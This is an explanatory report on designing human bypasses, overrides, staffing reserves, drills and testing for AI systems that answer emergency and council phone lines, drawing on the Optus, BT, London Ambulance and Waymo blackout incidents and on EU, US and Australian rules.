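The red emergency stop button on a factory machine lets anyone nearby stop it without going through its normal controls. European machinery law requires the button to be available at all times, whatever mode the machine is in. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it. The law treats the stop as a backup to guards and other protection, so manufacturers can't use it as a substitute for them.

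In the classic emergency-stop circuit, current flows through closed contacts in the button to a relay that keeps the motor's power on. Pressing the button opens the contacts, which releases the relay and cuts power to the motor. A cut wire also stops the motor, which makes the fault apparent. The 1997 edition of IEC 60204-1, the international standard for electrical equipment on machines, required this kind of stop to use only hard-wired electromechanical parts and not depend on software or a network. Later editions also allow electronics designed for safety.

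Stopping a saw makes it safe, but using the same button to stop a call centre's AI would leave callers with nobody to answer them. The relay is the part worth copying. Some office phone systems use their own power to hold a relay in place. When the power fails, the relay releases and connects an ordinary telephone directly to the outside line.

That arrangement detects a phone system that has lost power but not one that has frozen, since a frozen computer still draws power. Engineers solve this with a watchdog, a timer that switches the relay unless a program keeps resetting it. But the routine that resets the timer may keep running after the rest of the program has stopped working. A centre can avoid this by resetting the timer only when a test call has gone through the AI to a person's queue.

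### Direct dialling of 911

In December 2013, Kari Hunt's estranged husband killed her in a motel room in Marshall, Texas. Her nine-year-old daughter tried four times to call 911 from the room, just as adults had taught her. The phone system was working, but callers had to dial an extra 9 for an outside line, so her calls never left the building.

A federal law named after Kari Hunt covers phone systems with many extensions, such as those in hotels and offices. Users must be able to reach 911 from any phone that can dial, without an extra digit, code or prefix, even if other calls need one. The law applies to systems made, sold or installed after 16 February 2020, so some older systems may still require callers to dial 9 first.

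The system must also notify someone on the site, such as the front desk, if it can do so without an upgrade. A clerk who gets the notice can meet the ambulance at the door. Under the FCC's rules, the notice must not delay the call, so the call doesn't depend on anyone being at the desk.

The same test applies to an AI front end. Someone who knows only the number should reach a person without learning a code or phrase. An AI that transfers callers when they say "representative" fails this test for anyone who doesn't think of the word.

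### Lift alarms

Lift alarms produce many false calls, because people lean on the button or children press it. The European standard for these alarms, EN 81-28, provides for a filter that can discard an alarm when the lift is at a landing with its doors open, or when it is moving and then opens its doors normally, since a passenger in either case is not trapped. The rescue service can bypass the filter.

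The filter is a simple intermediary, but it can fail partially, as Optus did. If a faulty sensor reports that the doors are open when they are shut, the filter discards every alarm from a trapped passenger while the equipment otherwise looks healthy. Rescuers can avoid the problem completely by using their bypass, but since they receive no alarm, they have no reason to use it unless somebody else tells them that a person is stuck.

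People whom a filter can harm should be able to bypass it. A lift could pass on any alarm that someone presses three times within a minute, whatever the door sensor reports. Software that screens repeat calls about a car crash could send anyone who rings twice straight to a call-taker.

EN 81-28 also requires the equipment to make an automatic test call at least every three days. If the line fails at a random moment, the rescue service will find out a day and a half later on average. That delay may be tolerable for a lift that rarely traps anyone, but not for a line that takes hundreds of calls a day.

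### Choosing what starts the bypass

Four kinds of trigger are practical for a call centre, and they detect different failures:

| Trigger | What it detects | What it misses | When the bypass starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A dead or slow AI | A prompt but wrong answer | Within seconds, for each call |
| Real test calls | A broken function that the test uses | Faults that affect only callers unlike the test | After one or two failed tests, for everyone |
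| Caller's key press | Anything the caller notices | Callers who notice nothing or can't reach the keypad | At once, for that caller |
| Operator's switch | Anything staff learn about | Faults that nobody reports or believes | After staff decide, for everyone |

A timeout is the cheapest bypass to build, and it can be short if it sends the caller to a person. Suppose a working AI takes more than 5 seconds to reply to one call in 200. On a line with 1,000 calls a day, a 5-second limit would send about 150 callers a month to a person unnecessarily. A 20-second limit would avoid nearly all of these transfers, but it would leave callers in silence for 15 more seconds during a real failure. The shorter limit is better because the extra transfers only take some staff time, whereas the longer silence makes callers hang up.

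Timers also have to be compatible with each other. If the vendor's software tries three times for 10 seconds each before reporting an error, the centre may not learn of a failure for half a minute. The phone system needs its own, shorter limit, and anyone who changes either limit should check it against the other. Optus's experience with the Pixel phones shows that a timer that fixes one fault can expose another.

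Test calls are the best defence against partial failure, provided they imitate real emergency calls. A program can ring the line every five minutes, play a recording of someone saying her husband has collapsed, and check that the call reaches the right queue. A check that the server is running would have missed the broken transfer function.

In Australia, three out of four callers in the affected group failed to connect. If test phones there had failed as often, three test calls made five minutes apart would have had a 98% chance of revealing the problem within 15 minutes. But phone models behaved differently, so a centre that tested only one model might have found nothing wrong if that model could still connect. A test that checked only whether the call connected would also have counted a call that got through only because of Telstra as a success. Optus has since expanded its automated call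 testing and set up a team to monitor Triple Zero calls constantly, according to The Nightly's *Singtel flags Optus minority stake sale as telco faces pressure*.

Somebody has to choose how many failed tests it takes to start the bypass. If one failure were enough, a 1% rate of accidental failures at 288 tests a day would switch all callers to people almost three times a day. Requiring two failures in a row would reduce this to about ten times a year, if the accidental failures are unrelated, but it would take five minutes longer to notice a real fault.

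Test calls can't help people who ring between tests or whom the AI misunderstands in a way no test tried, so those callers need the key press. It works best if a recording in the phone system explains it before the AI speaks. "Press 0 at any time for a person" takes about three seconds. A key press can't be the only trigger, because smartphone users have to take the phone away from their ear and open the keypad, which is hard while giving CPR.

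The operator's switch covers failures that nobody designed for. Its weakness is that people take time to believe there is a problem, and that delay made up nearly all of the Optus outage. Centres can shorten the delay by letting any call-taker use the switch after two similar complaints, without first proving that the AI is at fault.

The switch should also be a changeover switch, so that one movement connects callers to people and then disconnects the AI. With two controls, someone will eventually use one and forget the other, as happened with the gateway and its traffic. In 2023, BT's staff found that switching to a backup under pressure can fail.

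### False use, maintenance and attackers

Any route that a person in danger can use without proving anything is also open to people who are not in danger. Triple Zero Custodian's *Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026), from the office that oversees Australia's emergency number, reports that Triple Zero received 14.6 million calls in 2025. Operators answered 11.7 million and passed on just over 9 million. For every ten calls that reached an emergency service, about six others did not. Direct dialling of 911 adds to such calls in offices where people press 9 for an outside line and 1 for long distance, then accidentally press 1 again.

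On a non-emergency line, callers who press 0 unnecessarily add little work for staff. Monterey County's system resolves about 30 of every 100 calls. If one in ten of those callers pressed 0 although the software could have helped them, staff would take three more calls per 100, and the AI would still handle 27. A centre that hides the key press to reduce staff workload would avoid only those few calls, and it would lose the trigger that detects problems the monitors miss.

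Maintenance is harder because a bypass that nobody uses can stop working without anyone noticing. In October 2025, Telstra discovered that some older Samsung phones might not reach Triple Zero when the Telstra and Optus networks were both down and only Vodafone's was available. The investigation began after one call failed in New South Wales the month before. Software updates could fix some of the phones, but about 49,000 could not be updated and the networks had to block them. Few owners can have known about the fault, because it appeared only when two networks failed together.

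Australia has since set up a national centre to test phones within and across networks, and ACMA's *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026) reports that a testing code for networks and phones has been registered. Customers can't easily do this testing themselves. The Schott review recommended encouraging them to test their own phones, but noted that this conflicts with a rule requiring phone companies to minimise non-genuine emergency calls. A separate test number would resolve the conflict, but the test would be useful only if its calls followed the same path as real emergency calls.

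Someone also needs to be responsible for maintaining the bypass. Optus' *Submission to Triple Zero Custodian* (2026) argues that each party along a call's path should be responsible for its own part, and that phone makers have no continuing duty if a phone later loses the ability to make emergency calls. Optus benefits from spreading the responsibility, but the gap it describes is real. In a call centre, the AI vendor, the phone supplier and the centre could each assume that another is maintaining the bypass. The contract with the AI vendor should state who tests the bypass and who pays when an update breaks it.

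Adding routes does not always help. The Senate committee that investigated the outage wants phone companies to let customers roam onto a rival's network when their own is unavailable. This would have helped in 2023, but it might have done little in 2025, when the Optus network appeared to be available and phones had no reason to leave it. The committee also proposes a reliable way to text Triple Zero. Texts differ more from ordinary voice calls than roaming calls do, so they might have got through despite the locked gateway.

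Attackers can use a bypass to flood the people behind it with calls. In October 2016, an 18-year-old in Arizona shared a link that made iPhones dial 911 repeatedly, and police in the town of Surprise received more than 100 hang-up calls within minutes. Mordechai Guri, Yisroel Mirsky and Yuval Elovici of Ben-Gurion University simulated a deliberate attack that year and calculated that fewer than 6,000 infected phones could block 911 across a state such as North Carolina for days. An AI front end may answer some of these calls, but an attacker's program can also press 0 to get past it.

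Without using the bypass, an attacker could also overload the AI until its timeouts send every caller to a person. The phone system therefore needs a simple filter that works without the AI during such an attack. For example, a recording could ask callers to press a randomly chosen digit before they join the queue. Callers who press nothing should wait longer but still reach a person, because some will be unable to press a key.

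The bypass is less attractive to attackers if it can do only one thing. Pressing 0 should put a caller in a queue and give no access to records or vehicles. The switch that turns the bypass on can be easy to reach, even remotely, because an intruder could at worst use it to send the staff more calls. Turning the bypass off should require someone in the control room.

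## Keeping people able to take over

A bypass sends callers to people who have to do the AI's work at short notice. Those people need recent practice and enough colleagues to share the load. Both are harder for a centre to maintain when its AI works well.

### How skills fade

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why operators of automated plants may be least able to take over when they are most needed. She wrote mainly about the process industries, where people who had once controlled a plant by hand now watched a computer do it.

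Experienced operators change a setting with a few well-timed actions, while beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching screens may perform like a beginner.

Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it, and they learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, and that later generations would lack their skills. A call centre will face this problem when it hires call-takers who have never worked without the AI. If the AI answers the routine calls, these recruits also miss the easy calls that beginners used to learn on.

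Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't know the current situation. Operators who control a process by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. A dispatcher whose software stops has to find out at once which crews are free, which patients are waiting and what messages the software has sent them.

Watching the AI does not keep people ready to take over. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a source where little happened for more than about half an hour. Asking them to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A centre that has staff monitor AI conversations should therefore rotate them at least every half hour and give them real calls in between.

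She bases her argument on scattered studies, so a centre can't use it to predict how quickly its staff will lose their skills. Call-takers also have an advantage over plant operators because they still handle emergencies every day. They are most likely to lose the skills that the software has completely replaced, such as getting an address from a caller when no location appears on the screen.

### What happens when the automation fails

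In 2014 the psychologist Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if the machine did more of a task or took over later stages of it.

For each experiment, they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings agree. A tau of +1 means every increase in automation came with a better result, −1 means every increase came with a worse one, and 0 means no pattern. For workload, a negative tau means people reported less work as automation increased.

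| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that operators reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better results in normal operation and worse results after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and in two of the 12 experiments participants reported a much higher workload with more automation.

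A tau of −0.34 means that people tended to do worse after a failure if the machine had been doing more, but tau doesn't measure how much worse. The difference could be one second or one minute.

The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments comparing machines that only analysed a situation with machines that also chose or recommended an action. The average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure, both from the same Berlin research group.

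Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe one of those two. They asked 56 engineering students to manage faults in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Some students worked by hand. The others had an aid that diagnosed the fault, one that also listed the repair steps, or one that carried out the steps once the student agreed. All three aids helped while in use, but when the researchers took them away, only students who had used the most automated one had trouble returning to manual work.

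If call-takers react in the same way, a program that displays "probable cardiac arrest" will weaken their skills less than one that also selects and sends the ambulance. A centre that lets software select and send ambulances should plan more practice for its dispatchers.

But 14 of the 18 pooled experiments used students, who may be a poor guide to how professionals perform. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. A computer helped the crews through their procedures with varying degrees of automation. Crews with more automation did no worse when something failed, and were more aware of what mattered, on the measure used. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

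Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the failure in the study was a valve stuck open in the plant, when it should have been a failure of the computer that guided the crews. They also objected that the study had only eight crews in each condition, and that the operators reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased. They conceded that few experiments had tested real operators and called the question open. Researchers have continued to argue about it.

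Both findings may be right. Good software can help experts deal with a broken valve and still leave them worse off when the software breaks. A call centre planning for the loss of its AI has to prepare for software failure, which the nuclear study did not test.

### Enough people to take the calls

Skilled call-takers still can't help if there are too few of them. Engineers measure telephone workload in erlangs, where one erlang is enough work to keep one call-taker continuously busy. If 140 calls arrive each hour and each takes three minutes, that is 420 minutes of work per hour, or 7 erlangs.

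Ten call-takers facing 7 erlangs are busy 70% of the time. If nobody hangs up, Erlang C puts the share of callers who have to wait at about 22%. Now suppose an AI has been handling another 3 erlangs and stops. The load rises to 10 erlangs, or 200 calls an hour:

| Load on ten call-takers | Callers who wait | Average wait across all callers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 erlangs | 22% | 13 seconds |
| 8 erlangs | 41% | 37 seconds |
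| 9 erlangs | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 9.5 erlangs | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 10 erlangs | Almost everyone, in time | Grows without limit |

Ten call-takers could keep up with 200 calls an hour only if none of them was ever idle. Calls arrive unevenly, so some call-takers will sometimes be idle, and the centre can't recover that lost time.

In a real centre, some callers hang up, which shortens the queue but leaves them without help. Many then redial. If redialling raised the load to 11 erlangs, 220 calls an hour would arrive, but the staff could answer at most 200. After two hours, about 40 callers would be waiting, and a new caller would wait about 12 minutes.

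The obvious remedy is to keep staff in reserve. With 10 erlangs of work, adding one call-taker leaves 68% of callers waiting and an average wait of about two minutes. Adding three cuts these figures to 29% and 17 seconds, which is close to normal service. DSIT notes that British police are expected to answer 90% of emergency calls within ten seconds. Meeting that stricter target in this example would take 11 call-takers at 7 erlangs and 15 at 10 erlangs.

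The centre therefore needs about as many people in reserve as the AI replaced. If they sit idle, the AI saves no staff time, so they should do useful work that they can drop at once, such as reviewing recordings of the AI's calls. They also need free desks and working logins, which the centre may have given up when it bought the AI.

Staff on call at home cost less but arrive late. If three people take half an hour to reach the centre while 11 erlangs of work come in, about ten callers will be waiting when they arrive. They bring the total to thirteen call-takers, who can answer 260 calls an hour and so clear the backlog in about 15 minutes. That delay may be acceptable on a non-emergency line, as long as the centre answers emergency calls first.

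Another remedy is to put off work that can wait. A recording can ask people with questions about towed cars to call tomorrow, and tell anyone who needs a person immediately to press 0. If this removed 2 of the 3 extra erlangs, the load would fall to 8 and the average wait to 37 seconds. But two hours at 2 erlangs would leave four hours of work for the next day, plus any complaint calls.

A centre can also send its overflow to a neighbour. Suppose two centres each have ten call-takers and 7 erlangs of work, and one loses an AI that handled another 3. Together they have 20 people for 17 erlangs. With a shared queue, about 39% of callers would wait, and the average wait across all callers would be 23 seconds. But if both centres use the same AI supplier and both systems stop, they have 20 people for 20 erlangs and neither can help the other. A centre should therefore choose a neighbour that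 does not use the same supplier.

A centre that cannot afford any of these remedies should give the AI less work. In the example, if the AI handles 1 erlang, the ten call-takers will have a manageable load of 8 erlangs when it fails.

### The London Ambulance Service in 1992

Staff may also be unable to take over because managers have removed the tools needed to do so. On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service switched to a computer that chose which ambulance to send. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how dispatching got out of control within hours.

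For months, staff had used parts of the system together with paper. Calls went into the computer, a printer produced a copy, and a team for each of three areas of London could correct an ambulance's status or choose a different ambulance. On the morning of the switch, managers took away the paper backup and told staff to use only the ambulances the computer proposed. They also rearranged the control room, separated the people who chose ambulances from those who radioed crews, and had staff treat London as a single area.

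The computer needed almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. It did not get this, because radio coverage was patchy and crews sometimes pressed the wrong buttons or none. The errors then fed on each other:

1. The computer lost track of some ambulances, so it sent two to one patient or chose one that was too far away.
2. Each inconsistency produced a warning message, and the messages piled up faster than staff could clear them.
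3. The growing list slowed the computer, and older messages scrolled off the top of the screen.
4. Patients waited longer and rang again, which added to the calls.
5. Crews had orders to keep radio conversations to a minimum, so they could not easily correct the mistakes.

At one point staff cleared the list of warnings to speed up the computer, which probably left more patients without an ambulance. The average time to answer a call peaked at around ten minutes. Yet the service carried fewer emergency patients on each of the two days than on an average day that month. The extra calls were largely enquiries about where an ambulance was and duplicates that the system failed to recognise.

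The computer did not crash on those days, so staff waiting for a clear breakdown before taking over would never have seen one. By the time the problem was obvious, they had neither paper nor a reliable list of ambulances. The problem therefore came less from fading skills than from a design that kept staff from using the skills they had.

On the afternoon of 27 October, the service went back to using the computer with paper and put more call-takers on each shift. Shortly after 2 am on 4 November, the system did crash. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time an ambulance went out. The standby computer did not take over, because nobody had tested it with the printers that staff were now using.

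This time people took over successfully. They listened to the recordings to make sure they had not lost a call, then worked with paper, radio and telephone. They had already used paper all week, and few calls came in at that hour, whereas taking over at six in the evening would have been much harder.

By the time of the report, no coroner had concluded that a late ambulance had caused a patient's death, although some newspapers had blamed the computer for deaths.

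### BT's emergency call outage in 2023

On 25 June 2023, a fault in BT's 999 service affected only some calls until staff tried to switch to a backup and cut off every caller in the country.

BT ran the 999 service on three groups of servers, each able to carry all the calls. At 06:24 BT noticed that calls were dropping when its operators connected them to the emergency services. According to BT Group (2023), no alarm showed which server group was at fault, so at 07:25 the engineers decided to switch from all three to the backup.

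Staff began the switch at 07:31. Ofcom's *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024) attributes the failed switch to human error, caused by poorly written instructions and a team that did not know the process. The staff took 15 minutes to realise it had not worked. They then put one group of servers back into service and happened to choose the faulty one. Nobody could reach 999 until the switch succeeded, at 08:37 for landlines and 08:50 for mobiles.

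The backup did not pass on the caller's location automatically, so call-takers had to ask for it, which made each call longer. It also struggled with the number of calls. DSIT said that calls people had failed to make earlier probably added to the demand. Longer calls and higher call volumes both increase the load in erlangs, so a backup that can handle an ordinary morning's calls may be too small after an outage.

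Ofcom later raised the official count of unsuccessful calls to nearly 14,000, made by 12,392 callers. It cut the fine by 30% because BT admitted liability and settled.

A single rehearsal might have exposed the bad instructions, but finding the lack of capacity would have required one with realistic call volumes. BT has since simplified the switch, which will probably help more than asking staff to be more careful, because the next team may be just as unfamiliar with it.

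BT handled the return better. It moved non-emergency traffic to the healthy servers first, watched it for about three hours, and only then began to move 999 calls. A centre that has repaired its AI can do the same, starting it on routine questions, such as those about opening hours, before giving it anything urgent.

### Waiting for a human in San Francisco

Driverless taxis caused the opposite problem during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The taxis kept working, but they sent requests for help faster than people could answer them.

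The outage cut power to nearly a third of the city and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. So many requests came in that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

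Poor mobile reception made it worse. The Gaslamp article *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the outage delayed some confirmations because it affected local connectivity. The power cut had created the need for human help and also made that help harder to reach.

Waymo told California's regulator that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 stoppages. According to the county's transport authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and at least three cars got in the way of emergency crews. These cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

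Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also had a queue. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. San Francisco's emergency management director said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that the city's dispatchers called the line 31 times in all.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a fleet has 800 cars, one in a hundred asks for help in a typical 20 minutes, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That is four minutes of work, or 0.2 erlangs. If a power cut makes every car ask once in the same 20 minutes, the work rises to 400 minutes, or 20 erlangs. A team with ten times the staff it usually needs would still fall far behind.

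A default-to-human rule, such as the one in New Orleans, can create the same surge at a call centre. During a chemical leak, software that sends every unfamiliar call to a person will send nearly all calls to people at once. The rule is still right, but the centre has to plan its reserve for a day like that rather than an average one.

Waymo is changing its software to use information about power cuts, so that its cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it does so by removing human checks. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can handle dark junctions, although the company does not say how many involved human confirmation.

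When one cause makes many machines request the same confirmation, a person could give it once for all of them. A supervisor could confirm that the lights are out across a district, just as a call-centre supervisor could tell the software that a strong smell of gas in one suburb is a known leak. Each machine also needs a safe action to take while it waits. A taxi should pull over before it sends its request, and a call centre's AI should keep the caller on the line.

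### Manual shifts, drills and written procedures

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A call centre could turn off its AI for an hour a week and bring in enough extra staff to cover the calls. The first trials should be at quiet times and later ones at busy times, since staff who cope at 2 am on a Tuesday may not cope on a Friday evening. If urgent callers wait longer than a set limit, the supervisor turns the AI back on.

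Where live practice is too risky, the centre can use a simulator. Bainbridge thought a very primitive one could teach how a process generally behaves, but that training fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. Call-takers could practise finding an address with just a colleague playing the caller and a screen with no location data. Practising a switch between phone systems requires the real equipment or an exact copy.

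Drills should include cases where the software gives a wrong answer, as well as cases where it breaks down. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which an automated aid gave a false diagnosis, and between 21% and 75% of participants accepted it. Most of them had not checked it properly. People who had seen the aid fail in training checked it more. An instructor could therefore play a call in which the software enters the wrong street and see whether the call-taker notices.

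These planted errors belong in training, not in live calls. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. In an emergency service, a planted error could also hurt someone.

Some drills need other organisations to take part. DSIT found that BT and the British emergency services tested their plans regularly but often separately. On the day of the outage, the public got different advice about which other numbers to ring, and the fire service had no alternative number. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, wants robotaxi companies to join tabletop exercises and, where a city asks, exercises on the road. The requirements would grow with the size of the fleet.

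People under pressure also need instructions short enough to follow. For a centre with a single switch that moves calls from the AI to staff, one card could be enough:

1. Any call-taker may order the switch after two similar complaints. Tell the supervisor, but don't wait for a reply.
2. Turn the switch to "people".
3. Ring the line from a mobile phone. If a person doesn't answer within 20 seconds, send all calls to the neighbouring centre.
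4. Don't reconnect the AI to fix a failed switch.
5. Print the list of open incidents and ring back anyone the AI has promised help.
6. Call in the reserve.

The third step would reveal a failed switch in under a minute, whereas BT's staff needed 15 minutes. The fourth would stop staff from restoring the faulty equipment. The fifth requires a list stored outside the AI, so the centre should save one every few minutes. The centre can find unclear wording by asking someone who has never made the switch to try it using only the card.

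An instruction card can't cover everything. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence for whatever the instructions leave out. Drills should therefore sometimes include a problem that isn't on the card, such as a switch that works for landlines but not for mobiles.

The cost of all this is mostly staff time. These are illustrative figures for a centre with 50 call-takers:

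| Practice | Example | Staff hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Individual exercises | 30 minutes a month for each call-taker | 300 |
| Manual hours | AI off for one hour a week, with three extra staff | 156 |
| Full drills | Two a year, with 15 people for four hours | 120 |
| Written procedure | Writing it, then four short reviews a year | About 40 |

The total is about 616 hours, or roughly a third of one full-time job. An AI that handles 3 erlangs for 12 hours a day saves about 13,000 hours a year, so the practice would use less than 5% of that time. Keeping three reserve staff on standby for those 12 hours a day would use up the entire saving, unless they had other work to do while they waited.

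## Testing and approving the arrangement

Before callers depend on an AI, the centre has to test whether the AI's limits, the override and the bypass work together. The law gives only limited help. European law treats much emergency-call software as high-risk, but the main duties do not apply until December 2027. American and Australian rules mostly bind the companies that carry the calls.

### What the law requires

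The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if its purpose is to evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch crews or set the order of dispatch. Such software is legal, but its suppliers and users have extra duties. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool like Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alert is high-risk. So is software that flags urgent callers in a queue, even if a person decides what to do about the flag, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose. Software that only transcribes a call and picks out keywords is not high-risk, but if the transcript feeds a program that ranks callers, the Commission would assess the two together.

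By this reasoning, the New Orleans screening tool would probably be high-risk in Europe. AI that carries the network traffic of emergency calls would not fall into this category, although the Commission accepts that it can affect whether the service is available. A separate category for critical digital infrastructure may cover it. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

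The Act's rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to notice faults, disregard or reverse the system's output, and halt it "in a safe state", which in a call centre has to mean that callers reach a person. The rule sets no minimum time for overseers to act. A veto that nobody has time to use is hardly effective oversight, but a centre would have to argue that from the general wording.

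The Act is less strict about backups. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to perform consistently and suppliers to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions, but it says only that robustness "may be achieved" through redundancy, such as a backup plan.

The centre's own duties come closer to requiring a bypass, because a centre that must suspend its AI needs to be able to run safely without it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, users of high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee them and keep logs for at least six months. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, a centre that has reason to think normal use may create a risk must report this without undue delay and suspend the system.

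These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this kind of software. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A public call centre that installs an AI today could therefore run it for more than three and a half years before the duties apply.

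American 911 reliability rules that took effect on 10 August 2026 apply to companies that route and deliver 911 calls and explicitly exclude call centres and 911 authorities, according to the FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2026). For internet-based networks, these companies must certify that they have automatic rerouting, continuous power, backup sites elsewhere and monitoring from several locations, or explain what they do instead. Certificates are due 18 months after the FCC announces the compliance dates. State 911 authorities can then request copies, which would help a centre map its call chain. AI that answers calls inside the centre appears to fall outside the rules, as in the draft.

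The FCC also softened its standard for these networks. Its 2025 proposal called for measures sufficient to eliminate all single points of failure, according to the FCC's *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026). The final rule instead calls for companies to "reasonably mitigate" the risks.

Australia has tightened its rules since the 2025 Optus outage. An industry code requires phone companies to thoroughly test any change that may affect emergency calls (ACMA, 2025). Since November 2025, they have also had to report outages in real time and test Triple Zero during upgrades and maintenance (Critical Comms, *Optus update*). A law that took effect on 31 October 2025 formally established the Triple Zero Custodian and raised the maximum penalty for breaking the emergency call rules.

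These rules address the kind of failure that stopped calls at Optus, but they were written for networks and phones. A state ambulance service could put an AI between callers and its dispatchers without the tests now required for a firewall upgrade. *Senate report demands Triple Zero overhaul* (Crosby, 2026) reports that a Senate inquiry recommended further changes in September 2026, including nationalising the service, though these recommendations are not law.

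### Advice and safety standards

In December 2025, the US agency CISA, Australia's cyber security agency and partner agencies in several countries published the most relevant government advice on using AI in the computers that run factories, pipelines and power grids. Their principles are that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these systems, and that operators should keep people in charge and plan for the AI to fail. The advice is for industrial plants, but a call centre could write the same principles into its contract with a supplier. AESIA, Spain's AI agency, also advises on backup plans in its *Robustness guideline*.

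IEC 61508, the main international functional-safety standard, grades safety devices by how often they fail when needed. For devices that act only occasionally, the lowest grade allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100, and the next allows between one in 100 and one in 1,000. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at any grade above the lowest.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that only helps engineers design a device. It also discusses putting a conventional system around the AI to take over when the AI leaves set limits. The report describes methods but contains no requirements that a supplier could be certified against. Standards in general are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

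A call centre can express reliability as these standards do, by setting a maximum failure rate. For example, it could replace "the AI recognises emergencies accurately", which no test could disprove, with "the AI's rate of failing to transfer emergencies is below one in 1,000".

### Silent running beside staff

In silent running, the AI processes real calls while staff handle them as before, without seeing its answers. The centre later compares the AI's answers with the staff's. Someone who doesn't know which answer came from the AI should check each disagreement against the recording and what the crew found. The centre should also check some calls on which the AI and the staff agreed, because both can miss the same emergency.

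The number of serious emergencies in the test matters more than the number of calls. In Copenhagen, about one call in 152 was a cardiac arrest, so 1,000 calls would include six or seven. An AI that missed two of them and made no other mistakes would be 99.8% accurate. A test would need about 46,000 calls to include 300 arrests.

Silent running can't show how staff will react to the AI's advice, and their reaction is what limited the AI's benefit in Copenhagen. If the AI is meant to talk to callers, silent running tests only how well it listens, because it can't reply. Staff can test its replies by playing callers. After that, the AI can take a small number of real calls while a call-taker listens to each one, ready to take over.

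### Repeated and slightly varied calls

An AI that handles a call correctly once may fail when it hears the same call again, or when the caller changes a few words. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this at Google with 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into 136 sets of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer all four versions correctly four times each.

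Small differences between models on single tries became large when the models had to get all 16 answers right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the second.

A model that was right 98% of the time and made mistakes at random would answer correctly 16 times in a row about 72% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 92.4% of the time, because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time and half from questions that it failed only sometimes. Repeating a call finds occasional mistakes, but testers have to change the call to find wordings that the AI always gets wrong.

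Testing one version of each emergency is not enough. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the four-version sets with any failure had only one version that caused it. A tester who picked one version at random from such a set would miss the problem three times in four.

The exam doesn't predict how often an AI will mishandle emergency calls. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already failed, and visual mistakes accounted for 73% of wrong answers. On text-only sets, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter measure. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but the researchers did not test whether they could get 16 right in a row.

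The exam's wrong answers also suggest what testers should try:

- **A familiar call with one changed detail.** In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. A caller could ask about a towed car and then mention that a baby is in the back seat.
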